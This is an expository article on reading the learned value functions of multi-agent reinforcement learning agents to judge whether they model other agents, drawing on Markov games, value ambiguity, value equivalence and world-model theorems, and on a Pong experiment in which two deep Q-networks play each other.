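# Reading learned value functions to tell whether reinforcement learning agents model other agents

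## Value functions and what it means to model another agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward they can expect from their current situation. When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do. Researchers have therefore examined value functions, and the neural networks that compute them, for signs that an agent anticipates what other agents will do.

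In the video game Pong, two players each slide a paddle up and down to stop a ball from getting past. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two neural networks to play each other and recorded how much reward each one predicted during a rally. Each network's estimate dropped whenever the ball travelled towards its own paddle and rose whenever the ball travelled towards its opponent's. The rise could reflect a prediction that the opponent may miss. A network could also produce the same curve after learning only that a ball near the far edge tends to come before a point, without representing an opponent at all. Telling these two cases apart first requires exact definitions of "value" and "model".

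### Markov games and value functions

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov game, also called a stochastic game. As *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines it, the game is in some state s at each time step, and every agent i picks an action aᵢ. Together, these actions form the joint action a. The game then moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and each agent receives its own reward Rᵢ(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and joint action. In Pong, the state holds the positions and motion of the ball and paddles, the joint action is one move from each player, and a point gives +1 to the scorer and −1 to the other player. In other games, all agents receive the same reward, or their interests are partly shared and partly opposed.

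An agent's policy πᵢ is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes or remembers. In many environments, the agent sees only part of the state. A recurrent network carries some of its activations from one step to the next as memory, so it can retain information from earlier observations, including how another agent has behaved.

The return is the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less:

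u = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The state value V(s) is the return an agent can expect from state s if it follows a given policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a and follows the policy from then on. Values obey a recursive rule, the Bellman equation, which breaks the expected return into the next reward plus the discounted value of wherever the agent lands. For agent i in a Markov game where policies depend on the current state, it reads:

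Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) [ Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the joint action a in state s. If the agents choose independently, it is the product of each agent's probability of taking its own action. The formula for the value of the ego agent (the agent under study) therefore includes the opponent's policy.

Some made-up numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose the ball is heading for the opponent, who misses 30% of such balls. A miss pays +1 and ends the rally. A successful return pays nothing and leads to a state worth −0.2 to the ego agent. With γ = 0.9 the present state is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = 0.174. Against an opponent who misses only 10% of the time, the same sum gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × (−0.2) = −0.062. The ball and paddles are where they were and the value has changed sign. (A better opponent would lower the −0.2 too, so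 the real drop would be larger.)

The equation assumes that someone knows T and all the policies. A learning agent generally knows neither, and has to estimate values from what happens to it. Q-learning, the method behind the Pong players, does this with one correction per step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum runs over the agent's own next actions a′, and the learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the old estimate. Suppose the Pong player values "up" at 0.20 in some state, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. It moves up, gets no reward yet, and lands in a state whose best action it values at 0.50. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45, the error is 0.25, and the estimate rises by a tenth of that, to 0.225. The next time it moves up in that state, the opponent reaches the ball, and the best action afterwards is worth only −0.10. The target is now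 0.9 × −0.10 = −0.09, and the estimate falls to 0.1935.

Over thousands of updates, the agent's estimate settles near an average that reflects how often opponents reach the ball, even though the agent never records in this procedure that an opponent did so. The value therefore reflects the opponents' habits, but it may not be possible to infer those habits from the value, because different expected futures can produce the same number.

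### Independent learners and centralised critics

The Pong players are what the field calls independent learners. Each ran its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q from the screen image, and learned from its own rewards. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of the environment. Albrecht and colleagues write this out as a change to the transition probabilities. From agent i's side, the chance of reaching s′ after its own action aᵢ is:

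Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

The sum is over the other agents' possible joint actions a₋ᵢ, and the product is over the other agents j. Tᵢ already includes their policies, so the learner would be unable to distinguish an opponent who tends to go left from a slope that tends to make things roll left, provided both had the same effects.

The textbook describes a foraging task on an 11 by 11 grid with two agents and two items. Either agent can collect the light item alone, but the heavy item needs both agents to stand beside it and collect it at the same time. Two independent Q-learners, each with a plain table of values, found the best joint solution, in which one agent walks straight to the heavy item and waits while its partner collects the light item and then joins it. The waiting agent's table holds only one number for each state and action, though an onlooker would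 say that the agent expects its partner to come. The partner's position is part of the state, so the number for waiting can depend on where the partner stands.

Like waiting for a partner, exploiting an opponent's weakness does not prove that an agent models the other agent. In a simplified soccer game from the same book, an independent Q-learner outperformed minimax Q-learning against a hand-built opponent. Minimax Q-learning assumes a perfect adversary, so it learned a generally robust strategy. The independent learner adapted to the opponent it faced, although it had no component for modelling opponents.

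The approach's weakness is that the other agents usually learn too, so the "environment" keeps changing. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of a chess player whose poor opening works until the opponent learns to counter it. If the player trains on a store of past games, as deep Q-networks do, the old wins stay in the store and continue to push up the opening's estimated value. A high estimate may therefore reflect how the opponent used to play.

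A second family of methods uses one network, the policy network or actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to estimate values. The training algorithm makes an action more likely if it leads to a higher return than the critic predicted, and less likely if it leads to a lower one. An independent critic receives only its own agent's observations. A centralised critic typically receives the observations of all agents, and sometimes their actions or the full state of the game, although each agent still acts on its own observations. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, class methods with a centralised critic as hybrids between centralised and decentralised training.

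The textbook's speaker-listener game shows why people use the extra inputs. The speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal but can only send a number, and the listener can move but doesn't know the goal. A critic that reads both agents' observations can estimate the return much better than one that reads only one agent's, and in the book's experiment agents trained with it reached higher returns. But its estimate then depends on the goal, which the listener never saw. If the estimate drops because the listener is walking towards the wrong landmark, that is not evidence that the listener knows it is going the wrong way. A critic can also have too little information. If it reads only the current observation, it must give the same value to two histories that end in the same observation, even though a policy with memory can tell them apart and act differently.

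After training, the actor chooses actions without the critic, which may have been discarded. Many deployed policies therefore have no value estimate that a researcher can read directly. A deep Q-network keeps its action values because it chooses actions by comparing them. For an actor-critic agent, the researcher has to save the critic from training, train a new one on the finished policy, or search the actor's activations for something that behaves like a value. Only the last option examines information that the acting agent has.

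### Five grades of modelling

The literature on agent modelling (also called "opponent modelling", a name left over from games like chess) defines a model broadly. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) describes it as a function that takes some part of the observed interaction history and returns a prediction about another agent, such as its next action, class of behaviour or goal. This definition works well when an engineer wrote the function and can point to it. Nobody can do that in a trained network, so the definition needs a second condition about use. Here, a model of another agent means internal information about that agent's goals, traits or policy that the ego agent uses to predict it and to choose its own actions. Information that is in the network but doesn't affect what the ego agent does is not a model in this sense.

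The phrase "models the other agent" can describe very different abilities. The following scale separates five of them, with the example of a delivery robot that meets another robot in a narrow corridor.

1. Reacting to its position. The robot slows down when something is two metres ahead, and would do the same for a rolling bin.
2. Predicting its usual behaviour. The robot expects the other to go through the door first, because the robots it trained with mostly did.
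3. Holding a separate estimate of its goal or ability. The robot carries the information that this one is heading for the lift, or that it is slow.
4. Updating that estimate for an unfamiliar agent and acting on it. A new machine hesitates at two doors in a row, and at the third the robot goes first.
5. Representing its beliefs or its learning. The robot stops because the other hasn't seen it yet, or gives way today because the other is still learning who gives way.

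An agent at grade 1 has no model of other agents in the sense just defined. Judging from their construction, the foraging agents seem to belong here, as does any independent learner whose values only reflect its opponents' habits. Such values predict the opponents' behavior in a loose sense, but they contain no forecast of the opponents' actions that one could isolate from the value and alter.

Fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, has such a forecast in plain view. Each player counts the other's past moves and best-responds to the frequencies. In the textbook's run of rock-paper-scissors, the opponent has played rock once and paper three times after four rounds. The model is then 25% rock, 75% paper and no scissors, which makes rock worth −0.75, paper 0.25 and scissors 0.50, and the player throws scissors. The same idea carries over to Markov games. The agent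 keeps a count for each state and computes the value of its own action as:

AVᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ Qᵢ(s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) Πⱼ π̂ⱼ(aⱼ | s)

Qᵢ now values joint actions, and π̂ⱼ is the agent's estimate of agent j's policy. When π̂ⱼ changes, the agent can immediately recompute the value of every action without new experience of reward. An independent learner has no such estimate, so it would have to relearn its values step by step. Fictitious play keeps updating its counts, so it would eventually adapt to an unfamiliar agent. It stays at grade 2 because the counts describe only the other agent's behavior, not what produces it.

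Grade 3 requires an estimate of what lies behind the other agent's actions. Albrecht and Stone mention classes such as "aggressive" and "defensive", as well as current goals and plans. They also describe how chess programs long assumed a flawless opponent, until researchers recognised that a program could do better by exploiting the known limits of real players. A grade 3 estimate must be able to differ between two agents in the same place on the board. Even so, a network could recognise each of the ten partners it trained with but have no useful estimate for an eleventh.

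Grade 4 requires the agent's estimate to change with evidence from an unfamiliar agent, and its behaviour to change with the estimate. A textbook example in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma shows this link exactly. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect in each of ten rounds. Each receives a penalty of 1 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives no penalty and the other receives a penalty of 5. The ego agent thinks its partner is one of two types. Coop always cooperates. Grim cooperates until the ego agent defects, then defects for the rest of the episode.

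Against either type, cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last brings a total penalty of 9. Defecting from the start brings no penalty against Coop and 27 against Grim, so the agent should do it only if it gives Coop a probability above two thirds. At even odds it should cooperate. Suppose that in an earlier episode the agent saw this partner keep cooperating after a defection. Grim never does that, so the probability of Coop rises to 1, and the best opening move changes from cooperating to defecting solely because the agent's estimate of its partner has changed.

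At grade 5, the ego agent models the other agent as having beliefs and behaviour that can change. Albrecht and Stone trace work on recursive reasoning ("I believe that you believe…") back to the 1980s, and distinguish agents with fixed behaviour from agents that adapt, including ones that build models of others in turn. An agent acting on an outdated belief will do something that couldn't be predicted from its goal and ability alone, and psychologists use such cases to test for theory of mind. An agent that is learning will respond differently later, partly because of what the ego agent does now. To handle this, the ego agent must account for how its actions affect the other's future behaviour.

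A result can reach different grades for different traits. An agent might track strangers' abilities very well and know nothing of their goals, so a result can reach grade 4 for one trait and grade 1 for everything else. Each grade determines what the evidence has to rule out. Evidence for grade 3, for instance, has to rule out that the agent makes the same forecast for everybody.

### Why the grade matters

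The practical value of modelling other agents is easiest to see with unfamiliar partners. Albrecht and Stone call it a key requirement for effective collaboration when there is no agreed protocol for coordination or communication. The foraging agent that waits by the heavy item had a partner that always came, because the two learned together. If it is paired with a newcomer that stands still, the state stays the same from one step to the next. A fixed table of values then returns the same action every time, so the agent may well wait until the episode ends. An agent at grade 4 could conclude that this partner isn't coming and go for the item it can carry alone. Scores with familiar partners won't show which kind of agent is being tested.

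People are strangers of this sort to most trained agents. Anyone who deploys a robot or a vehicle around people would like to know what it expects them to do, such as whether it expects a pedestrian to step back and whether it would detect one who doesn't. An agent can behave well in tests by using either a forecast of people in general or an estimate of the particular person it faces, and the two fail in different circumstances. The tools for finding this out are at an early stage, and in February 2025 Poupart and colleagues still described interpretability work on multi-agent deep reinforcement learning as "anecdotal".

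## What a value estimate can reveal about other agents in theory

An action value is an average over everything that could happen next, including whatever the other agent does. Suppose that two agents choose at the same moment in state s, the ego agent taking action a and the other agent taking action b. The joint value Q(s, a, b) is the return the ego agent can expect from that pair of actions. The ego agent has to choose before it knows b, so its own action value weights each joint value by how likely b is:

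Q(s, a) = Σ π(b | s) Q(s, a, b)

The sum is over the other agent's possible actions b. Fictitious play computes such a sum from its stored forecast, whereas an independent learner estimates the left-hand side by averaging its own rewards. The identity holds for the true action value in both cases, so a value can imply something about the other agent even if the network doesn't represent that agent. The payoffs determine how much it implies.

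### Working back from values to the opponent's actions

In a one-shot game, both agents act once and receive their payoffs, so the joint values are the payoffs. Suppose the ego agent chooses between L and R while the opponent chooses between x and y. The ego agent receives 1 if the actions are L and x or R and y, and 0 otherwise. If the opponent plays x with probability p, then Q(L) = p and Q(R) = 1 − p. An accurate value of 0.7 for L therefore implies that the opponent plays x with probability 0.7.

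Now give the opponent a third action, z, which pays the ego agent 0.5 whatever it does.

| Ego agent's action | against x | against y | against z |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

An opponent who plays x or y at even odds makes both L and R worth 0.5, and so does an opponent who always plays z. The values are identical even though the first opponent's choice is random and the second's is perfectly predictable.

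The earlier reading of 0.7 no longer holds either. Q(L) is now P(x) + 0.5 P(z), so 0.7 fits an opponent who plays x 70% of the time and y 30%, one who plays x 40% of the time and z 60%, and every mix in between. Subtracting Q(R) from Q(L) still gives P(x) − P(y), which is 0.4 in all these cases. A researcher could report that x is more likely than y by 40 percentage points, but not how likely x is.

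The payoffs form a matrix M, with one row for each of the ego agent's actions and one column for each of the opponent's. If p is the column vector of the opponent's action probabilities, the values are Mp. Adding a row of ones to M encodes the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. In general, a researcher who knows the payoffs can recover every possible mix from the values if and only if this enlarged matrix has full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others.

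If two mixes produce the same values, the enlarged matrix maps their difference to zero. With full column rank, only the zero vector maps to zero, so the two mixes must be identical. Without full column rank, some nonzero vector also maps to zero, and adding a small multiple of it to a mix that uses every action gives a different mix with the same values. The table's matrix lacks full column rank even with the row of ones, because the column for z is the average of the columns for x and y.

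If the opponent has n actions, the ego agent needs at least n − 1, or the payoff matrix has too few rows to recover the opponent's mix in general. Having that many isn't always enough. In the example, the ego agent has two actions and the opponent has three, but the mix still can't be recovered in general. Some extreme mixes can be, since Q(L) = 1 is possible only if the opponent always plays x.

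A state value contains less information than a set of action values because it combines them into one number. If the ego agent in the two-action game plays L and R with equal probability, its state value is 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 for every opponent. If it always plays the better action, a state value of 0.7 is consistent with an opponent who plays x either 70% or 30% of the time.

This inference assumes that the researcher knows the payoffs. Otherwise, Q(L) = 0.7 could simply mean that L gives 0.7 whatever the opponent does. In a longer game, the joint values take the place of the payoffs, and each includes the value of the next state, which depends on what the opponent does later. To infer the opponent's next paddle movement in Pong from a value, a researcher would first have to know how the rally would go after each possible movement. If the opponent sees the ego agent's move before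 responding, it can play a different mix of actions against L than against R, so the researcher has to infer each mix from the value of that move alone.

### Value ambiguity and belief maps

Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, found the same loss of information in an agent's expectations about its own future and called it value ambiguity. In their example, action a₀ leads from the start state s₀ to s₁, and action a₁ leads to s₂, with no reward for either move. In s₁, a₀ earns a reward of 2 and a₁ earns 1. In s₂, a₀ earns 1 and a₁ earns 2. An agent that goes on to choose well gets 2 by either route, so the start state has a value of 2, and a researcher can't tell from that value which route the agent will take. Theorem 1 generalises this to any environment with more than one optimal policy, where nobody can reconstruct the expected future from the values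 after training.

The theorem depends on a tie between optimal policies, but a tie doesn't determine whether a researcher can recover predictions about an opponent from the values. In the game with z, values of 0.7 and 0.3 make L the only best action, yet more than one opponent mix fits those values. In the game without z, L and R tie when the opponent plays x half the time, and the researcher can still recover the mix exactly.

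The theorem also applies only to the agent's output values. Yau and colleagues set aside the agent's internal computations, and their proof uses a table of values, which contains nothing else to inspect. A deep network that outputs 0.5 against both opponents could still have different activations for "x or y" and for "z". Their proof therefore does not fully support their conclusion that no after-the-fact method could recover an agent's expected outcomes.

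Their remedy is to record the expected future while the agent learns. Alongside each Q(s, a), the training program keeps what they call a belief map, H(s, a). This is a table with an entry for every state and action in the environment, and each entry estimates how often the agent will visit that pair after taking a in s, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning corrects Q(s, a), the program makes a matching correction to H:

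H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [ 1(s, a) + γH(s′, a*) − H(s, a) ]

Here 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 for the pair just visited and a 0 everywhere else, and a* is the action with the highest Q in the next state s′. The rule copies the Q-learning update but counts a visit where Q-learning counts a reward. Multiplying each expected count by the reward for that pair, and adding up, should therefore return the value:

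Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a)[s̃, ã] R(s̃, ã)

The sum runs over all pairs of a state s̃ and an action ã. Yau and colleagues prove that this consistency condition holds after every update if Q and H both start at zero and the reward depends only on the current state and action. For example, suppose α = 0.5 and the agent takes a₀ in s₁ for the first time and receives 2. Q(s₁, a₀) rises from 0 to 1, and the map's entry for that pair rises from 0 to 0.5. The entry times the reward, 0.5 × 2, equals the new Q-value of 1, and later updates preserve this match. After training, the map for going up has a 1 at (s₁, a₀) and the map for going down has a 1 at (s₂, a₁), so a researcher can see that the same value of 2 comes from two different futures. In a simulated taxi task, Yau and colleagues compared the maps for the best and second-best actions and found a real tie of this kind between two different policies.

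Deep networks start from random weights, so the proof doesn't cover them, though a second network can learn an approximate map. The method also works best when there are few states.

A belief map could cover another agent if the states recorded what that agent did. Yau and colleagues made a similar change for blackjack, where the reward depends on cards the player can't see, by adding end states for going bust, winning, drawing and losing. In the payoff game, the map's entries for x, y and z would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0 against the mixed opponent, and 0, 0 and 1 against the constant one. The map shows researchers the future over which the values add up rewards, but it is not a model of the opponent, because the agent never uses it to choose an action.

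### Values describe the training data

Even an exact reading of a value reflects only the opponents in the training data, as with the chess opening whose old wins kept its estimate high. The blackjack experiments show the same dependence on training data. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed store of past experience. With a hand of 7 against a dealer showing 5, the second agent's map put more weight on eventually going bust after taking a card, and the agent stopped drawing early, although its cards were no more dangerous than the other agent's. In a footnote, Yau and colleagues say that such mismatches between training and test are particularly common in multi-agent systems, where other agents' behaviour can change.

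In the payoff game, a researcher might misread Q(L) after the opponent changes. Suppose the ego agent has learned an accurate value for L against an opponent who plays x 90% of the time, then faces a new opponent who plays x 20% of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1, the old estimate still has 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the weight after ten more plays of L. On average, Q(L) is then 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.2, or about 0.44. A researcher who reads this as the probability that the opponent plays x would be wrong about both opponents.

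### The same number with and without a forecast

Inferring a model of another agent from a value estimate is difficult for two reasons. First, several predictions about the other agent can produce the same value, so it may be unclear which one the value corresponds to (the identification gap). Second, even when only one prediction fits, a network can produce the right value without making a prediction (the mechanism gap). A belief map helps identify the prediction but doesn't show whether the network makes one.

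Suppose two players have each played ten rounds of the game without z, and each one's opponent played x seven times. One player chose L every round and averaged its rewards, which gives L a value of 0.7. The other counted the opponent's moves and computed 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, which also gives 0.7. If the rules change so that L earns a reward of 2 against x, only the counting player can work out the new value of 1.4 without more play. The counting player can also estimate the value of R as 0.3 without having tried it, while the averaging player has no estimate for R.

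Values can sometimes rule out a shared forecast. In this game, any single forecast makes Q(L) and Q(R) add up to 1. If the averaging player tried L against an early opponent and R against a later one, it might end up with values of 0.7 and 0.6, which no mix of x and y can produce. But values that add up to 1 don't show that a player used a shared forecast, because a player who averages for long enough against a fixed opponent also ends up with values that add up to 1.

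Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe the averaging player's way of learning as retrospective. Standard model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no explicit model of the environment, improves a policy on past data. Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents among other learners need prospective learning, which improves a policy on a predicted future. Their argument is about the training rule and leaves open what a trained network computes. A recurrent network trained retrospectively against many opponents could learn to forecast them because forecasting earned more reward.

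### When the values are wrong

Learned values contain errors, and the payoffs determine how much those errors change the inferred probability. If L pays 1 against x and 0.9 against y, then Q(L) = 0.9 + 0.1p, where p is the probability of x. An error of 0.02 in the value therefore shifts the inferred probability by 0.2. The rank condition holds here, but the inferred probability would be of little use.

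The joint values may also be wrong if a researcher takes them from a trained network instead of from the rules of the game. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) tested how well small networks can learn joint values. Six agents shared one reward in each of several one-shot games, and the networks learned from 100,000 joint actions chosen at random. Some designs used a separate network for each agent or small group, trained to predict the whole reward. Others were factored Q-functions, which estimate the joint value as a sum of terms for single agents, pairs or triples.

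In a game called the Platonia dilemma, a team of six agents earns 6 if exactly one of them sends a telegram and nothing otherwise. All the designs that split up the value overestimated the joint action in which nobody sends. The averaging identity suggests why. When each of the other five agents sends with probability 1/2, sending is worth 6 × 1/32, or about 0.19, because all five have to stay silent. Staying silent is worth 6 × 5/32, or about 0.94, because any one of the five may send. Both averages are correct for partners who choose this way, but if all six agents act on them, nobody sends and the team earns nothing.

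Adding up single-agent terms doesn't fix this. With these payoffs, the best-fitting sum gives a value of about 2.81 when no agent sends, although the true value is 0, and about 2.06 when only one does, although the true value is 6. It therefore ranks the two outcomes in the wrong order.

In the Climb game, the team earns 6 if all six agents choose a particular action, nothing if only some of them do, and 3 if none of them does. Only the factored network with a term for every pair of agents valued full coordination correctly. The version with a term for every triple gave it a large negative value, although the game has no negative payoffs. Castellini and colleagues suggest that misjudging this best joint action lowered the network's total error across all 729 joint actions. A researcher who used this value as a payoff in the averaging identity would draw false conclusions about the partners,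 even if the rest of the analysis were correct.

### Different models with the same values

Two different opponents can produce the same values, which is an instance of a more general result about models of environments. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) define a model as a set of rewards and transition probabilities. They call two models value equivalent if both give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of functions that assign a number to each state. If the opponent's policy is fixed, it is part of the transition probabilities, so a model can be wrong about the opponent and still be value equivalent to the true model.

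Each added policy or function can rule out some of the candidate models, much as an added row can raise the rank of the payoff matrix. If the rewards are known, the transition probabilities of a world with 10 states and 4 actions have 360 free dimensions. By Grimm and colleagues' bound, with four independent policies, five independent functions leave at most 200 of these dimensions and ten leave none, so only the true model remains if it was among the candidates.

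That guarantee requires functions of every kind, and a trained agent provides only value functions. In the follow-up *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) considered the models that give every policy its correct value function. Several different models can do this, and planning with any of them produces an optimal policy. If part of the state never affects any value, a model's dynamics for that part can be arbitrary. An agent could therefore plan perfectly with a model that is completely wrong about its opponent's movements, as long as those movements don't affect any value. Grimm and colleagues argue that MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model to plan with, can be understood as searching for a model of this kind.

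The mixed opponent and the one who always plays z differ in this harmless way. L, R and every mixture of the two are worth 0.5 against both opponents, so the ego agent loses nothing by confusing them. If the ego agent gains a third action that yields 1 against z and 0 otherwise, that action is worth 1 against the constant opponent and 0 against the mixed one. Adding its row gives the payoff matrix full column rank, and the ego agent now benefits from telling the two opponents apart. An agent that can handle many tasks therefore has reason to keep more distinctions than an agent with only one task.

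### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a theorem in *General agents contain world models*. Their agent receives the environment's history and a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues prove that querying such an agent's policy is enough to recover approximate transition probabilities.

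The proof turns each probability into a series of bets. Suppose a delivery robot shares a corridor with a neighbour who gives way 30% of the time. A researcher offers the robot a choice of two goals. It can press a red button and then try to pass 100 times, succeeding overall if the neighbour gives way at most k times. Or it can press a blue button first, and succeed if the neighbour gives way more than k times. A capable robot presses blue when k is well below 30 and red when k is well above. By varying k and noting where the robot switches, the researcher gets an estimate of 0.3. For a true probability P, the error is at most:

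√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.3 and a flawless agent, the error bound is about 0.065 for goals of depth 101 and 0.02 for depth 1,001. Long sequences are essential, and Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals due at the next step, its policy puts no useful bound on the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered fairly accurate models on average, even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

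This is consistent with the results on value ambiguity. Each new goal works like a new row in the payoff matrix, so a policy that covers many goals contains far more information than the values for one reward. The Pong players learned a single task, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The theorem also has limited relevance to other agents because it assumes an environment with only one agent. A neighbour can be treated as part of that environment only if its policy is fixed and depends only on the current state, which the ego agent must see in full. The researcher then recovers a transition model that already includes the effects of the neighbour's policy. Separating out that policy requires the rank argument again, so the researcher must know where each of the neighbour's actions would lead, and different mixtures of those outcomes must be distinguishable. A neighbour that is still learning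 breaks the assumption that transition probabilities stay constant, and one with a private goal or memory breaks the assumption that the agent sees the whole state. At best, then, the theorem supports the second of the five grades of modelling, a prediction of the other agent's usual behaviour. Richens and colleagues add that the theorem establishes that the policy contains a model, without showing how the agent uses it.

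*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the proof to agents that see only part of the state and choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. This bound is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the red and blue buttons already meets a standard of one half, and its choices contain no information. Cifuentes points out a limitation of the extension, which is that the goals refer to the true state, so an agent may achieve one without being able to tell. If the goals refer to observations instead, an agent can be optimal in a world where every state looks the same while knowing nothing about that world. A partner's hidden goal would fall under this version of the theorem only if the ego agent's tasks referred to it.

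Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, use a different method to get a predictive model of the agent's observations. They assume that episodes can restart, so a researcher can recreate a history and query the agent again from the same point.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to a result about modelling individual partners. Its result requires agents to perform well only on average, and it covers agents that have to rely on memory. The tasks are again bets, this time on whether some event will follow a given series of actions. A yes-or-no bet on whether a partner will step back reveals only part of the agent's forecast, since "yes" is the best answer at both 60% and 90%. Nayebi proves that even a full set of perfect answers can fail to identify the underlying probabilities. To identify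 them, the researcher can instead offer the agent a choice between betting on the partner and entering a lottery with known odds, and repeat the offer at many different odds. An agent whose forecast is 60% should take the lottery at 70% and refuse it at 50%.

Nayebi also shows when an agent must remember the difference between two histories. Suppose two partners stand in the same spot. One has hesitated at every door and will step back with probability 0.9, and the other has pushed ahead and will step back with probability 0.1. If the agent's memory is the same for both, it must place the same bet on both, and its average success rate is then at least 44% below the best possible. An agent that does better must have a different memory for each history.

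The requirement covers only distinctions that the tasks test. If no task depends on whether a partner steps back, a good agent need not remember which partners hesitated. If a task does depend on it, a separate label for each familiar partner would still meet the requirement. The agent's value output might not show the difference between two partners who behave in opposite ways, because its expected return can be the same with both.

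## Value estimates recorded during play

A value trace is the sequence of value estimates that an agent produces during a game. Traces are easy to collect because a deep Q-network already computes these estimates, so a researcher only has to log them beside the video. The Pong experiment by Tampuu and colleagues is a good early example of the method. It also shows how easily a researcher can move from a rising curve to a claim about what an agent expects its opponent to do.

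### Two networks playing Pong

Both networks received the same screen images and chose among four actions: up, down, stand still, and fire, which puts the ball back into play. They trained for 50 epochs of 250,000 steps each, or 12.5 million steps. The share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first million steps and stayed there for the rest of training.

Losing the ball always cost a player 1 point of reward. What changed between experiments was the reward for putting the ball past the other player, which ranged from +1 to −1. At +1 the game is ordinary competitive Pong. At −1 both players lose a point whenever the ball goes out, so each does best by keeping the rally alive. The agents' behaviour after training followed these incentives:

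| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

Random actions alone restart the game after about 400 frames, so the agents with nothing to gain from a rally had stopped serving. The cooperative agents averaged 655 hits, but the number varied widely between games because they sometimes kept the ball in play indefinitely by moving to the top edge and hitting it back and forth horizontally. The edge is safer because a random action can push a paddle there in only one direction.

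In the competitive game, each network's estimate fell as the ball approached and rose as it moved away, and these changes were larger when the ball was faster. The server's estimate also rose slightly as soon as the ball was back in play, which is why the competitive agents learned to serve quickly. In the cooperative game, which had no positive rewards, the estimates were only slightly negative while the ball was slow. They fell when the ball sped up and again once it was too late to return it.

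Tampuu and colleagues describe the cooperative agents as expecting to miss the fast ball. Both players receive the same penalty when either one misses, so the lower value could reflect an expected miss by either player, a clear case of value ambiguity. The published traces cover only a handful of annotated moments from one competitive and one cooperative exchange, with videos of others. The 2017 journal version presents the same kind of figures as screenshots, without the underlying data. Both versions state that the values correlate with game situations and the speed of the ball, but neither quantifies the correlation.

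In the competitive traces, both networks predicted rewards near 0.5 in most situations, although two equally skilled players should expect about zero. One player's gain is the other's loss, so if both estimates described the same future play, they would add up to zero, not 1. Tampuu and colleagues attribute this to a known bias of Q-learning. The update uses the highest of several imperfect estimates, which is more often too high than too low. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is off by 0.1, up or down at random. The higher estimate is 0.1 in three cases out of four and −0.1 in the fourth, which averages 0.05, and the update passes that excess on to earlier states.

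According to the 2017 version, an agent can play well even when its value trace is biased. Adding 0.5 to the value of every action doesn't change which action is best. But the height of a biased trace is not a reliable measure of the chance of winning. If only the next point counted, a value of 0.5 for both players would mean that each had a 75% chance of winning it, which is impossible.

### What the caption claims

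The caption for one moment of competitive play states that the left player "predicts that the right player will not reach the ball", because the ball is moving rapidly upwards. The journal version keeps the sentence. Taken literally, it means that the network forecasts another agent's movement.

A competing explanation is that the network has learned which arrangements of ball and paddles tend to come before a point. During training, a fast ball going up while the right paddle was too low usually led to a reward of +1, so the network gives that arrangement a high value.

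The caption has some merit. The network can't have been trained on every possible screen, so its estimate must generalise, and to generalise well it probably needs something like the relation between the paddle's distance and the time the ball has left. That relation is much of what a person would mean by "won't get there". But it would apply equally well to a sliding gate, which is not an agent with a policy. This kind of deep Q-network also takes in only a short stack of recent frames and has no memory beyond them, so two opponents who look alike over those frames get the same value, however differently they played in earlier rallies. At most, then, the caption could describe a prediction of how opponents usually move (the second of the five grades).

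Tampuu and colleagues explain the drops by saying that even a well-trained agent may miss the ball, since at least 5% of actions during training were random. They don't mention a forecast. If the ball takes 20 decisions to cross the screen, a player has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of making at least one random choice in that time, although many such choices would do no harm.

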